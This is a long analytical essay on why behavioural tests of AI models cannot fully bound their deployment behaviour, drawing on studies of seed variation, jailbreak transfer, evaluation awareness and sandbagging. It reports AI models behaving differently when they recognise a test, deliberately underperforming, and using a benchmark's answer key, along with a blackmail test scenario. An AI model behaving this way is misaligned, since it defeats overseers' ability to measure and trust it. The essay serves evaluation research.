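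No practical measurement of test loss would detect this. Enough random requests would detect it in principle, but no number of them would if the prompts had a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified setting, they show that for any positive divergence, some model stays within it but lacks this ability on sufficiently long prompts.

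The argument has two limits. First, a proof that some model exists doesn't show that training would produce it, so the experiments with seeds are also needed. Second, safety testers can write the request about the weapon themselves instead of waiting for it to turn up in random text, and a handful of runs would then distinguish A from B. The argument therefore applies to them only for requests that they fail to think of.

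Reizinger and colleagues also point out that models with identical answers can respond differently to further training. For example, a neuron that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same output when a = 1 and b = 1 as when a = 10 and b = 0.1. But under the usual training rule, a small step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The second network therefore starts to change about fifty times as fast as the first, even though no prompt could have distinguished them before training. Tests of the original model are thus an uncertain guide to how easily someone could retrain it, which matters if a developer plans to publish the weights.

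### Recovering a known model from its choices

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, worked backwards from behaviour to the model that produced it, whereas the earlier experiments all start with models and look for differences. Neuroscientists often ask which artificial network best predicts human choices and treat that network as the best account of how people see. Avitan and Golan tested whether this procedure picks the right model when the model that produced the behaviour is known.

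The choices came from a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. Each of 20 vision models represents a photograph as a list of numbers. For each model, Avitan and Golan fitted a matrix that transforms these numbers so that their similarities predict about 4.5 million human choices. If S_bc is the similarity of photographs b and c after the transformation, the probability of choosing a is

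P(a) = exp(S_bc/T) / (exp(S_ab/T) + exp(S_ac/T) + exp(S_bc/T)).

They set T, which controls how random the choices are, so that simulated choices were as inconsistent as people's.

Then they picked one model, generated artificial choices from it, and fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch. The procedure succeeded if the model that had generated the choices also predicted new ones best. Guessing at random would succeed 5% of the time. They ran 600 simulations for each amount of training data. The procedure succeeded less than 20% of the time with a few thousand training choices, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million.

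The mistakes were systematic, with one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly scoring highest on data that another model had generated. Giving every model the same number of adjustable values did not help. When Avitan and Golan allowed less adjustment, they recovered the right model more often, but all the models predicted human choices less well. Models were especially hard to recover when fitting had changed their representations the most.

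Like Avitan and Golan, safety evaluators have to infer which of several flexible candidates produced noisy behaviour. An evaluator who can assume any level of effort can fit almost any completion rate, as the running example showed. But Avitan and Golan were comparing vision models to find out which representation produced the choices. A safety evaluator may not care which of two candidates is correct if both would be equally harmless in deployment, so a recovery rate below 80% does not mean that more than a fifth of safety conclusions are wrong.

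The simulation was too easy in another respect, because the right model was always among the 20 candidates. Avitan and Golan say this is never the case for real brains, and an evaluator's list of candidates may also omit the right model. Adding ten more candidates lowered the recovery rate to about 70%. Still, evaluators could copy the method with little effort by simulating test results from each candidate and checking how often their own analysis picks the candidate that produced them.

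### Refusals in language models

The closest experiment to safety testing is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a model complies. The researchers pretrained three models with different seeds on each of 25 data collections. They then put each model through the same safety training in two separate runs with different seeds, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers compared how often the two models in each pair complied with each prompt.

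| What differs between two models | Correlation of compliance rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| Seed of the safety training only | 0.984 |
| Seeds of pretraining | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data and seeds | 0.779 |

These correlations are corrected for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt. Their squares give the share of the variation in one model's rates that the other's can account for. This share is 97% when only the safety training differs, 66% when the pretraining seed differs, and only slightly lower, at 61%, when the data differs too. So which prompts succeed against a model depends mostly on the particular pretraining run. Even repeats with the same data and seed resembled the original run barely more than a run with a new seed did, because tiny differences in hardware calculations add up during training.

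The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in how often they comply overall. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%, though all three estimates have wide intervals.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) also reports overall rates. Two small language models were fine-tuned on harmless instructions with five seeds each, then tested to see how many of 440 unsafe requests they fulfilled. The widest gap between seeds, among dozens of comparisons, was 73% versus 82%. Part of that gap may be sampling error, because repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

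### Whether the differences concern safety

The largest differences, such as the 66-point range on HANS, are in accuracy. The gender study is the clearest example of models with matching scores that differ in something closer to safety. The refusal experiments measure safety directly, but they match models by how they were trained rather than by a capability score.

Refusals also differed less. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often got one of their models to comply. Another model, trained on the same data but with a new pretraining seed, complied with those prompts about 7% less often. The widest gap Fraser and colleagues found was nine percentage points.

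Models with equal scores could differ by more than these gaps. D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the size of each training step, would reveal many more equally good models than varying the seed. The refusal experiments did not cover rare, severe actions by agents, or models that behave differently when they notice a test. They also used small models. The effect of sharing a pretraining run was slightly weaker at a billion weights than at 150 or 300 million, but testing whether that trend continues would require pretraining a frontier model three times, which few developers would do.

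A developer that repeats a pretraining run, even with the same data and seed, should probably also repeat the jailbreak tests, because the new model may fail on different prompts than the original did.

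## When behaviour depends on being tested

The retrained models in those experiments differed by accident. A model's behaviour can also depend on the test itself, because every request contains hints about where it came from. A benchmark question may be far more specific than a customer's would be, and a test sandbox may contain a password that is suspiciously easy to find. If the model behaves differently when such hints are present, the evaluator's own test changes the behaviour she is trying to measure.

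*Evaluation awareness* means that a model's behaviour depends on cues that point to a test, whatever the mechanism. Santos-Grueiro requires only that the cues be statistically associated with testing, even loosely. The dependence may be strategic, with the model pursuing different objectives inside and outside tests, or it may be fragility, because the model has overfitted to the usual format of test prompts. His theorem covers both cases, which nobody can distinguish by observing the model's behaviour in the test.

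### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

The theorem concerns the alignment hypotheses described earlier, which are complete accounts of an agent's behaviour. It has three premises.

The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of histories, H_E, where a history h is the sequence of inputs and actions up to some point. This premise holds for every benchmark, however large.

A policy π_θ(a | h, z) gives the probability of action a after history h when a cue has the value z. Under some of the hypotheses being considered, this probability may vary with z. Language models can easily respond to the cue in this way, since it is usually text in the prompt.

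Finally, there are two hypotheses, θ and θ′, that agree on everything in H_E but disagree elsewhere. For example, under θ the model refuses every harmful request, under θ′ it refuses them only if the prompt mentions an evaluation, and every prompt in the test mentions one.

Under a hypothesis θ, the probability that the test produces a particular history is

P_θ(h_t) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ P(o_i | h_{i−1}) π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z) dz,

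where the product runs over the steps i = 1 to t. P(z | E) is the probability of each cue value in the test E, and P(o_i | h_{i−1}) is the probability that the evaluator sends the input o_i next. Neither depends on the hypothesis. The last factor does in general, but θ and θ′ agree on it throughout the test. The two integrals are therefore equal, and so is the distribution of any score that the evaluator computes from the histories. The likelihood ratio between θ and θ′ is 1 for every possible result, so no method of choosing between them from test results beats a coin toss.

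A critic could fairly object that this proves very little. Tests cannot separate two hypotheses that agree on everything tested, so the third premise is nearly the same as the conclusion, and the proof does not use the second premise. Santos-Grueiro doesn't really dispute this. He calls the theorem illustrative and says that such pairs exist simply because testing is finite and nothing has fixed the behaviour elsewhere. The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular model has a dangerous counterpart that behaves the same under testing. That depends on whether the third premise holds for candidates worth taking seriously.

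The second premise matters more than its absence from the proof suggests. Suppose that a model's behaviour depended only on the task, and that the developer tested 10,000 tasks drawn at random from those that customers send. That is a tiny part of all possible tasks, but the share with a harmful action would estimate the rate among customers to within a percentage point. Finite testing alone does little damage to an average. But if the test copies contain a cue that the customers' originals lack, the sample estimates the rate in the presence of the cue, and a million more tasks with the same cue would be no better. (Santos-Grueiro also shows that the gap between test and deployment can only be small if the cue says little about which of them is taking place.)

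### A gridworld and a small language model

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulation in which an agent must cross a 10 × 10 grid without falling into lava. In the test, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment they are missing half the time, but the lava is just as deadly. One agent always takes the safe path. Another takes it only where guardrails are plentiful, and otherwise risks a shortcut.

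In 100,000 test episodes, the safe agent failed 9 times and the unsafe agent 8 times. In 100,000 deployment episodes, the safe agent failed 24 times and the unsafe agent 48,381 times. A rule about blue tiles is enough to make the unsafe agent behave differently in deployment, even though it has no concept of a test.

His other demonstration uses a real language model, Meta's small open-weight Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. He fine-tuned it on about 1,500 examples. Each prompt appeared once after a preamble that announced an evaluation, with REFUSE as the correct output, and once after a preamble that announced deployment, with COMPLY as the correct output. These labels stand in for full answers, so the experiment produced no harmful text. On new prompts with the preambles used in training, the model gave the correct label every time.

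Santos-Grueiro claims only that a language model can learn to choose between two labels by reading the preamble, which is hardly surprising. The more interesting finding is that this took only one pass over the data, a few hundred training steps and an ordinary fine-tuning method. Training did not avoid a special rule for tests, although some people hope it naturally will because policies with such rules are more complicated. But Santos-Grueiro put the rule into the training data himself, so we can't infer from this existence proof how probable such a policy is when nobody trains for it.

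He then reworded both preambles without changing their meaning:

| Preamble | REFUSE | COMPLY | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded evaluation preamble (1,440 cases) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Reworded deployment preamble (1,440 cases) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The model refused in 32% of cases when it was told it was being evaluated and 35% when it was told it was deployed. So it had apparently learned the wording of the original preambles but not the difference between a test and real use.

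Santos-Grueiro counts 459 correct choices out of 2,880, or 15.9%, and subtracts this from 100% to get a "policy risk gap" of 0.84. He reads the gap as the share of cases in which the model chose a different policy. I think this overstates the result, because the table shows that the model produced neither label in two thirds of the cases, so in those cases there was no choice of policy to compare. The rewording also shows that an evaluator could easily have caught this particular model by varying the preamble, since it would then have produced malformed output. A model that responded to the meaning of the preamble would be much harder to catch.

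### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues turn the gap between testing and deployment into a quantity that one can try to measure. They keep the task fixed and vary its context, which includes the system prompt, the tools, the formatting and anything else around the task. P_T is the average rate of some behaviour in test-like contexts, and P_D is its average rate in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The *Evaluation Differential* is

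ED = P_T − P_D.

The differential is negative if the behaviour is rarer in tests than outside them. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model could write equally good code in both settings and still take fewer covert actions in tests.

The grader has to apply the same rule in both contexts. If it judges test transcripts more strictly, scores will differ even if the model behaves identically. A model's behaviour can also shift with the context without the model recognising a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a parallel case from the UK's AI Security Institute's work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's prompt was phrased as a question.

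To compare different behaviours, Vishwarupe and colleagues also divide the differential by the typical spread of the individual scores. For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, the spread at a rate p is √(p(1 − p)), and they combine the two spreads by taking the square root of the average of their squares. In their earlier example, scheming occurs in 5% of test runs and 25% of deployment runs, which gives −0.20/0.34, or about −0.58. Rates of 40% and 60% have the same 20-point gap but give only −0.41, so the same gap counts for more when the behaviour is rare in tests. They sensibly recommend reporting both numbers, since a regulator's limit will normally apply to the raw rate.

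Their proof that an averaged score cannot reveal the differential uses the two policies mentioned earlier, which have the same average. Suppose that the evaluator runs half of her trials in each kind of context and reports one average,

M = ½P_T + ½P_D.

A policy that behaves well only in tests and a policy that behaves well half the time everywhere both have an M of ½, but the differential is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

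A third policy that behaves well only in deployment has the same average and a differential of −1. The identified range of the differential at M = ½ is therefore −1 to 1, every value it could have. A lower average narrows the range. If harmful actions occur in 5% of all trials, neither P_T nor P_D can exceed 10%, so the differential lies between −10 and +10 percentage points.

The proof is correct, but the evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the two contexts separately. However, many published scores come entirely from tests, so P_T is known and P_D could be anything. To estimate P_D, the evaluator needs a version of the task that looks like ordinary use, and Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish two reasons why she may not have one. She may lack the access or the budget to build it, or the task may exist only as a test, like a scenario invented by a red team (people who attack a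 system to find its weaknesses). In the second case, nobody can say what the deployment version would look like.

### How often models recognise tests

Models sometimes write that they appear to be in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports such remarks in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. A model may also process a situation as a test without writing anything about it, and detecting that requires examining the network's internals.

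Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way to look inside a language model. While the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in English, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, on the theory that such descriptions must contain much of the information in the activation.

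The descriptions suggest that Claude recognises an evaluation on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The figure is 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, although Claude never mentioned a test in its output. It is under 1% in real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

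In one simulated example, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and came across information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs it declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This refusal is compatible with a model that would never blackmail anyone and with one that refrains only in constructed scenarios.

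The descriptions can be wrong. One included a phrase about a white jacket that it wrongly attributed to the input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) find that descriptions with invented details usually still get the theme right. They acknowledge that they cannot check the measured recognition of being tested against the truth, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs, so they check whether it varies as expected. It appears more often in evaluations than in real traffic, and less often after they rewrite an evaluation to make it more realistic.

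The low rate in real conversations suggests that the method does not often produce talk of tests without basis. But those conversations differ from a coding benchmark in subject as well as origin, so real coding sessions would be a better comparison.

Figures from other assessments count different things, which makes it hard to see a trend:

| Model and material | What the figure counts | Share |
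|---|---|---|
| Claude on SWE-bench Verified | Problems with recognition in the activations | 26% |
| Claude in the destructive-coding test | Transcripts with recognition in the activations | 16% |
| Claude in real conversations | Transcripts with recognition in the activations | under 1% |
| Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation | Transcripts in which the model mentions a test | about 9% |
| Mythos Preview in the main behavioural tests | Transcripts with recognition in the activations | about 29% |

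The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for that model. The notes also break the behavioural audit down by turn (one step in a conversation). In 6.8% of turns, the activations clearly suggested that the model recognised a test. The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and both happened in 0.3%. A further 9.4% were ambiguous. In nearly all the turns where the activations clearly suggested recognition, the model didn't mention a test, so someone who read only the output would have missed it.

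But the internal method, which uses activations, found no recognition in about three quarters of the turns in which the model openly mentioned a test. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, and the same arithmetic applies here. If the method catches 0.3 out of every 1.1 turns with spoken recognition and does no better with silent recognition, the real share of turns with recognition is about 6.8% × 1.1/0.3, or 25%. This is a rough estimate from small rounded percentages. It also assumes that spoken and silent recognition are equally easy to detect, which can't be tested from the two samples alone. Anthropic considered the measured rate low enough to support, together with other evidence, a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases.

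The summaries of later system cards mostly describe recognition of tests as increasing. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote of "concerning hints" in Opus 4.8 but judged that they had only modest effects on behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a LessWrong commentary, says that the model mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos. It adds that results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite, but that Anthropic seemed confident those results were wrong. In June, Anthropic called the rates of recognition for Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized". Later that month it reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

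*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness, partly because monitors that read a model's written reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down. The per-turn figures for Mythos Preview support this concern, at least for that model.

None of these rates is an Evaluation Differential, because a model may recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Suppose that recognition is the only relevant difference between a test and deployment, that it never happens in deployment, and that the method detects all of it. Then recognition in 16% of runs can change the measured rate of destructive actions by at most 16 percentage points, because the other 84% proceed as they would in deployment. That limit is useful if the behaviour is common, but it barely helps a developer show that Claude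 deletes important files in fewer than one task in a thousand. Measuring how much recognition changes behaviour requires experiments that add or remove it.

### Why testing gives a floor for ability

Test cues can also affect how well a model performs. A success shows a model's minimum ability, but the evaluator should check which ability the model used. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised questions from BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, then found and used the answer key. Its correct answers prove that it can find an answer key, but they are much weaker evidence that it could have done the research.

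Failure is harder to interpret. The usual explanation is poor elicitation, meaning that a better prompt, better tools or further training might have produced a success. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, looks instead at the evaluator, who cannot reward a distinction she doesn't see. A grader who cannot tell a workable laboratory protocol from a plausible but useless one will give both the same mark.

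Mahran describes both the model and the evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. Each has a partition, which divides all possible inputs into cells, and two inputs are in the same cell if it cannot tell them apart. His one axiom is that a model's reply depends only on which cell contains the input. The model must therefore give the same reply to inputs it cannot tell apart, and it cannot have memory between questions. Random choices are allowed if the random seed counts as part of the input.

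In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the solutions into ten cells of two. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge shows the model a solution and accepts any reply it cannot distinguish from that solution, which here means any reply with the same final answer.

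The model may or may not read the reasoning, and it may or may not mistake an 8 for a 3. Counting the solutions it could pass in each case gives the highest score it could reach:

| Reads the reasoning | Tells 3 from 8 | Highest score if the judge reads only answers | Highest score if the judge also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 18 | 18 |
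| No | No | 18 | 9 |

With the first judge, a score of 20 proves that the model can tell 3 from 8. If it couldn't, it would give the same final answer to both and fail on one. But the score doesn't show whether the model reads the reasoning, however often the judge repeats the test. The second judge can find out, because a model that ignores the reasoning gets at most half of the solutions right.

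In general, if each of the model's cells lies inside one of the evaluator's, the model can pass every test the evaluator can grade, as long as each input has at least one acceptable reply. The model can work out from its own cell which of the evaluator's cells the input belongs to, and give a reply that is acceptable for that cell. But if the evaluator can distinguish two inputs that the model cannot, and no reply is acceptable for both, the model fails on at least one of them. The evaluator has to test both inputs to be sure of finding the failure.

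Passing the echo test on every input therefore proves that the model distinguishes at least everything the evaluator does, but it puts no limit on what else the model may distinguish. Mahran concludes that raising this minimum requires an evaluator that makes finer distinctions, because harder questions and better prompts don't change what the evaluator can tell apart.

If the evaluator cannot control the random seed, a model that confuses two inputs might pass by luck. Suppose it gives a reply acceptable for the first input with probability λ. The probability of a reply acceptable for the second is at most 1 − λ, so it passes both with probability at most λ(1 − λ), which is never more than ¼. If the evaluator tries each input ten times, the chance that the model passes all 20 trials is at most 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

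These results concern only what a model can tell apart, which is one part of ability. A language model that can copy out its prompt distinguishes every input from every other, so it passes the echo test even if it does nothing else well. Mahran acknowledges this. The half of the result about failing is therefore much less useful for language models, because their wrong answers mostly have causes other than an inability to tell inputs apart. He also assumes that two inputs are either distinguishable or not, whereas real models and judges distinguish them with varying reliability. Evaluators also cannot try every input.

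### The cooperation that a claim of inability assumes

Another result in the same paper applies more directly to ability. If a model can distinguish everything that some weaker model can, it could in principle behave exactly as the weaker model does. If it did, no evaluator who relied on behaviour could tell the two apart, however skilled. This depends little on the details of partitions. For example, a good chess player can play like a beginner, and someone who sees only the moves cannot rule out that the player is a beginner.

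Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Mahran's proof shows that a perfect imitation of a weaker model exists, but a real model would have to work out how the weaker one would answer, which may be difficult. He cites work in which researchers fine-tuned models to approximately match a weaker model's results. A skilled enough evaluator could find the differences that an approximate imitation leaves, but to show that they come from concealment, she would need some idea of how an honest weak model behaves. Otherwise she could mistake the imitation for a different weak model.

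Treating failure as a sign of sandbagging makes the problem worse. In the worked example, suppose a model reads the reasoning but hides this by always replying with a valid solution that has the right final answer. It scores 20 with the first judge. A detector that flags failures would never flag this model, but it would flag models that really do confuse 3 with 8. Mahran therefore recommends also testing any such detector on models that are actually as weak as the concealing models pretend to be.

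Asking the model doesn't help much either. The echo test will expose a model that falsely claims it can tell 3 from 8, but if a model claims it can't and behaves accordingly, no test of its behaviour can refute the claim.

An evaluator can conclude from a failure that a model lacks an ability only by assuming that the model cooperated. Mahran defines a cooperative model as one that passes whenever it is capable of passing, which requires it both to try and to know what the evaluator will accept. A model that tries but misunderstands the grading rule can fail even if it has the ability. In the running example, cooperation corresponds to w = 1, the assumption that the model tries in every run. If the model never completes the task, this assumption narrows the identified range of its success rate from between 0 and 1 to exactly 0, so the conclusion that the model is harmless comes entirely from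 the assumption.

The assumption is probably true for most models and most tasks. Developers train models to do what users ask, and models have little reason to do badly on an arithmetic benchmark. The assumption is less safe for tests of dangerous abilities, where developers also train models to hold back and a high score may have consequences for the model. Mahran mentions an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus appear to have underperformed without being given a goal that called for it. Tests that alter the model, for instance by training it further, can sometimes recover a hidden ability. His result does not cover these tests because the altered model is no longer the same one.

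In another experiment that Mahran discusses, Tice and others told Mistral Large to do its best on a maths test. The model also came across a developer's note that gave it an incentive to score badly, and it did. When the researchers deleted a remark in the system prompt about its answers being monitored, its performance returned to its full level. This is weak evidence from a single model, and Tice and colleagues did not establish why it underperformed. But an evaluator who had seen only the first scores could easily have concluded that Mistral Large was worse at maths than it is.

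## Bounding a property instead of estimating it

An evaluator who had only Mistral Large's first maths scores could assume that the model had tried, and report its success rate as its ability. Or she could assume nothing about its effort and report a range from the observed success rate to 100%. The second approach is an example of *partial identification*, in which the analyst works out every value of the target property that fits both the data and the assumptions she is willing to defend. She then adds assumptions one at a time to show how much each narrows the range.

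The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since the late 1980s. His *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) justifies it with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He complains that many researchers avoid this trade-off. They know they can't credibly estimate the quantity a policy depends on, so they estimate a different one that nobody needs. An evaluator does something similar if she reports the rate of harm in her tests to two decimal places and says nothing about the rate in deployment.

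*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, defines the "sharp identification region" as the set of all observationally equivalent values. A range can be correct without being sharp. For example, "between 0 and 100%" is correct for any rate, but it is sharp only if the evidence and assumptions rule out no rate.

### Tests that cover 90% of deployment

Suppose that a developer's tests cover 90% of the situations in which customers will use a model, and that the model does something harmful in 0.1% of the covered situations. Assume for now that the developer ran enough tests to make sampling error negligible, and that the model behaves the same way in a test as in the real situation it stands for. If u is the rate of harm in the uncovered situations, then

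overall rate = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × u = 0.09% + 0.1u.

The tests provide no evidence about u, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. The identified range of the overall rate is therefore 0.09% to 10.09%. Its width is the uncovered share multiplied by the width of the range for u, so more tests of the same situations would not narrow it. Wider coverage would narrow it, but the tests would have to cover about 99.1% of deployment to bring the upper end below 1% without any assumption about u.

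The developer can also narrow the range with assumptions:

| Assumption about the uncovered situations | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 10.09% |
| At most a hundred times the covered rate | 0.09% | 1.09% |
| At most ten times the covered rate | 0.09% | 0.19% |
| Between one and ten times the covered rate | 0.10% | 0.19% |
| The same as the covered rate | 0.10% | 0.10% |

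The assumption in the third row lowers the upper end by a factor of more than fifty, and nothing in the test results supports it. The developer might defend it with records of earlier models, if harm was never more than ten times as common in the situations testers missed as in the ones they tested. A developer who reports 0.1% as the rate in deployment implicitly makes the assumption in the last row. That assumption is hard to believe, since testers often miss situations because they are unusual.

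The 90% coverage figure also needs evidence. If the tests covered only 80% of deployment, the upper end would be 20.08% with no assumption about u, and 0.28% with the factor of ten. A grader that misses some harmful actions would widen the range further, because the covered rate would then be uncertain too.

The worst case in the table is finite only because a rate can't exceed 100%, whereas the amount of damage has no such limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm. A developer who wants to bound expected damage must first justify a limit on how much damage one event could do.

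### A poll with a 1.4% response rate

Opinion polls have the same structure, with nonrespondents in place of the uncovered situations. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters reached 1,532 registered voters, about 1.4% of those they called. Among respondents who chose between the two candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The usual formula gives a margin of sampling error of 2.5 percentage points.

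If nothing is known about the other 98.6%, Trump's true share could be anything from about 1% to 99%. Dominitz and Manski report the middle of this range, 50.1%, with a *total margin of error* of 49.3 points. They define this margin as the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which is the variance of the estimate plus its squared bias. For a response rate r and N respondents it is

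½ × √(r²/N + (1 − r)²).

A larger sample shrinks only r²/N. Even with infinitely many respondents, the margin for this poll would still be 49.3 points.

Dominitz and Manski then add assumptions. If between 30% and 70% of the non-respondents prefer Trump, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If Trump's share among non-respondents is at most ten points lower than among respondents, and no higher, the estimate becomes 49.5% with a margin of 5.1 points. His lead disappears, although the poll data are the same. (The conventional 2.5 points are 1.96 standard errors, while the total margin is the equivalent of one, so the real contrast is even larger than these numbers suggest.)

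The assumption of 30% to 70% comes from a Pew survey in which about two thirds of voters identified with one of the two major parties, split evenly between them. The survey's response rate was 4%. An outside source can narrow a range, but it often has the same weakness as the data it supplements.

### Sampling error on top of the range

With a limited number of runs, the ends of an identified range are themselves estimates. Suppose the developer in the coverage example ran 10,000 tests and found 10 harmful actions. The Wilson 95% interval for the covered rate is 0.054% to 0.184%. Putting these values into the equation for the overall rate widens the range from 0.09%–10.09% to about 0.05%–10.17%.

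That interval is slightly wider than it needs to be for most purposes. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish an interval that contains the whole identified range 95% of the time from one that contains the true value 95% of the time. The true value can't be close to both ends of a wide range. If it is close to the upper end, the interval misses it only when the estimate of that end is much too low. The analyst can therefore accept a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%, and extend the range by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. In the coverage example, this gives about 0.054% to 10.15%.

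This shortcut fails when the range is very narrow. If the tests covered almost all of deployment, the two ends would nearly coincide, the true value would be close to both, and the interval would miss it 5% of the time on each side. Its real confidence level would be 90%. Imbens and Manski correct this by extending the range by C standard errors, where C solves

Φ(C + Δ/s) − Φ(−C) = 0.95.

Here Δ is the width of the range, s is the standard error of its ends (the larger one if they differ), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. C is the usual 1.96 when Δ is zero and has already fallen to about 1.65 when Δ is twice s.

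Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that their most general result depends on an unstated assumption that the estimate of the width is unusually good when the width is small, and he proposed an alternative interval. The problem doesn't arise if the developer knows the coverage exactly and assumes nothing about u, because she then knows the width too.

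Sampling error hardly matters when the range is ten percentage points wide, but it matters much more once an assumption links the uncovered situations to the covered ones. With the factor of ten, the upper end is 1.9 times the covered rate, so it nearly doubles any error in that rate. After 10 harmful actions in 10,000 runs, the one-sided limit for the upper end is 0.32%, compared with 0.19% if sampling error is ignored. After 1,000 in a million runs, the limit is 0.20%. Extra runs are therefore worth paying for only if the developer can defend the factor of ten.

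### How far behaviour can differ between tests and deployment

The coverage example assumed that the model behaves the same way in a test as in the situation the test represents. If the model may react to test cues in any way, the tests don't bound its behaviour in the covered situations either, and the overall rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. A model can react to being tested only as far as its input reveals that it is being tested, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from this.

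Let R be the setting, either test or deployment, each with probability one half. Let Z be the model's entire input and A its behavior. The *mutual information* I between Z and R measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about R. Measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, it is 0 if test and deployment inputs follow the same distribution, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if every input reveals the setting.

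The setting affects the model's action only through what the model sees. By a theorem known as the data processing inequality, the action then can't contain more information about the setting than the input does. With equal probabilities for the two settings, the information in the action equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's actions in tests and its actions in deployment. That divergence is at least V²/2, where V is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Putting these steps together gives

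V ≤ √(2I).

"The model does something harmful" is one such event, so V also limits the size of the Evaluation Differential for harmful actions.

Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of test inputs and 40% of deployment inputs, and the two sets don't otherwise differ. The mutual information is then about 0.02 nats, and the gap can be at most 0.2. A model that causes harm exactly when the phrase is missing would reach this limit, with harm in 40% of tests and 60% of deployment. Above 0.5 nats, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out.

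A gap of 0.2 is large when the harm is rare. In the coverage example, the harm rate in the covered part of deployment could be as high as 20.1% instead of 0.1%, and the range for the overall rate would widen to 0–28.09%. To limit the gap to a tenth of a percentage point, the evaluator would need an I of no more than 0.0000005 nats. Even the best possible guesser would then correctly tell tests from deployment at most 50.05% of the time. Very few tests of an AI agent are likely to be that realistic, especially as clues accumulate over a long task. Twenty-five independent clues of 0.02 nats each could be enough to leave a bound that rules nothing out.

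*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the argument from probabilities to losses. If the loss from the model's behaviour always lies between 0 and B, the average loss in deployment can exceed the average loss in tests by at most B√(2I). As with sampling, the bound only helps if the possible damage has a maximum.

### Why a classifier cannot supply the missing number

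To use the bound, an evaluator needs an upper limit on I. Training a classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs, the obvious way to measure I, gives only a lower limit. If the classifier is right 60% of the time, I is at least 0.02 nats. A better classifier might be right 90% of the time on the same inputs, which would raise the lower limit to 0.37 nats. If a classifier does no better than chance, it may be too weak to detect a difference that the model under test can use.

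More elaborate estimates have the same problem. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) discusses training a neural network to estimate mutual information where private data may leak. In theory, the quantity the network maximises never exceeds the true mutual information, so a result near zero means only that this type of network detected nothing. Adding a second estimator that also gives a lower bound doesn't help.

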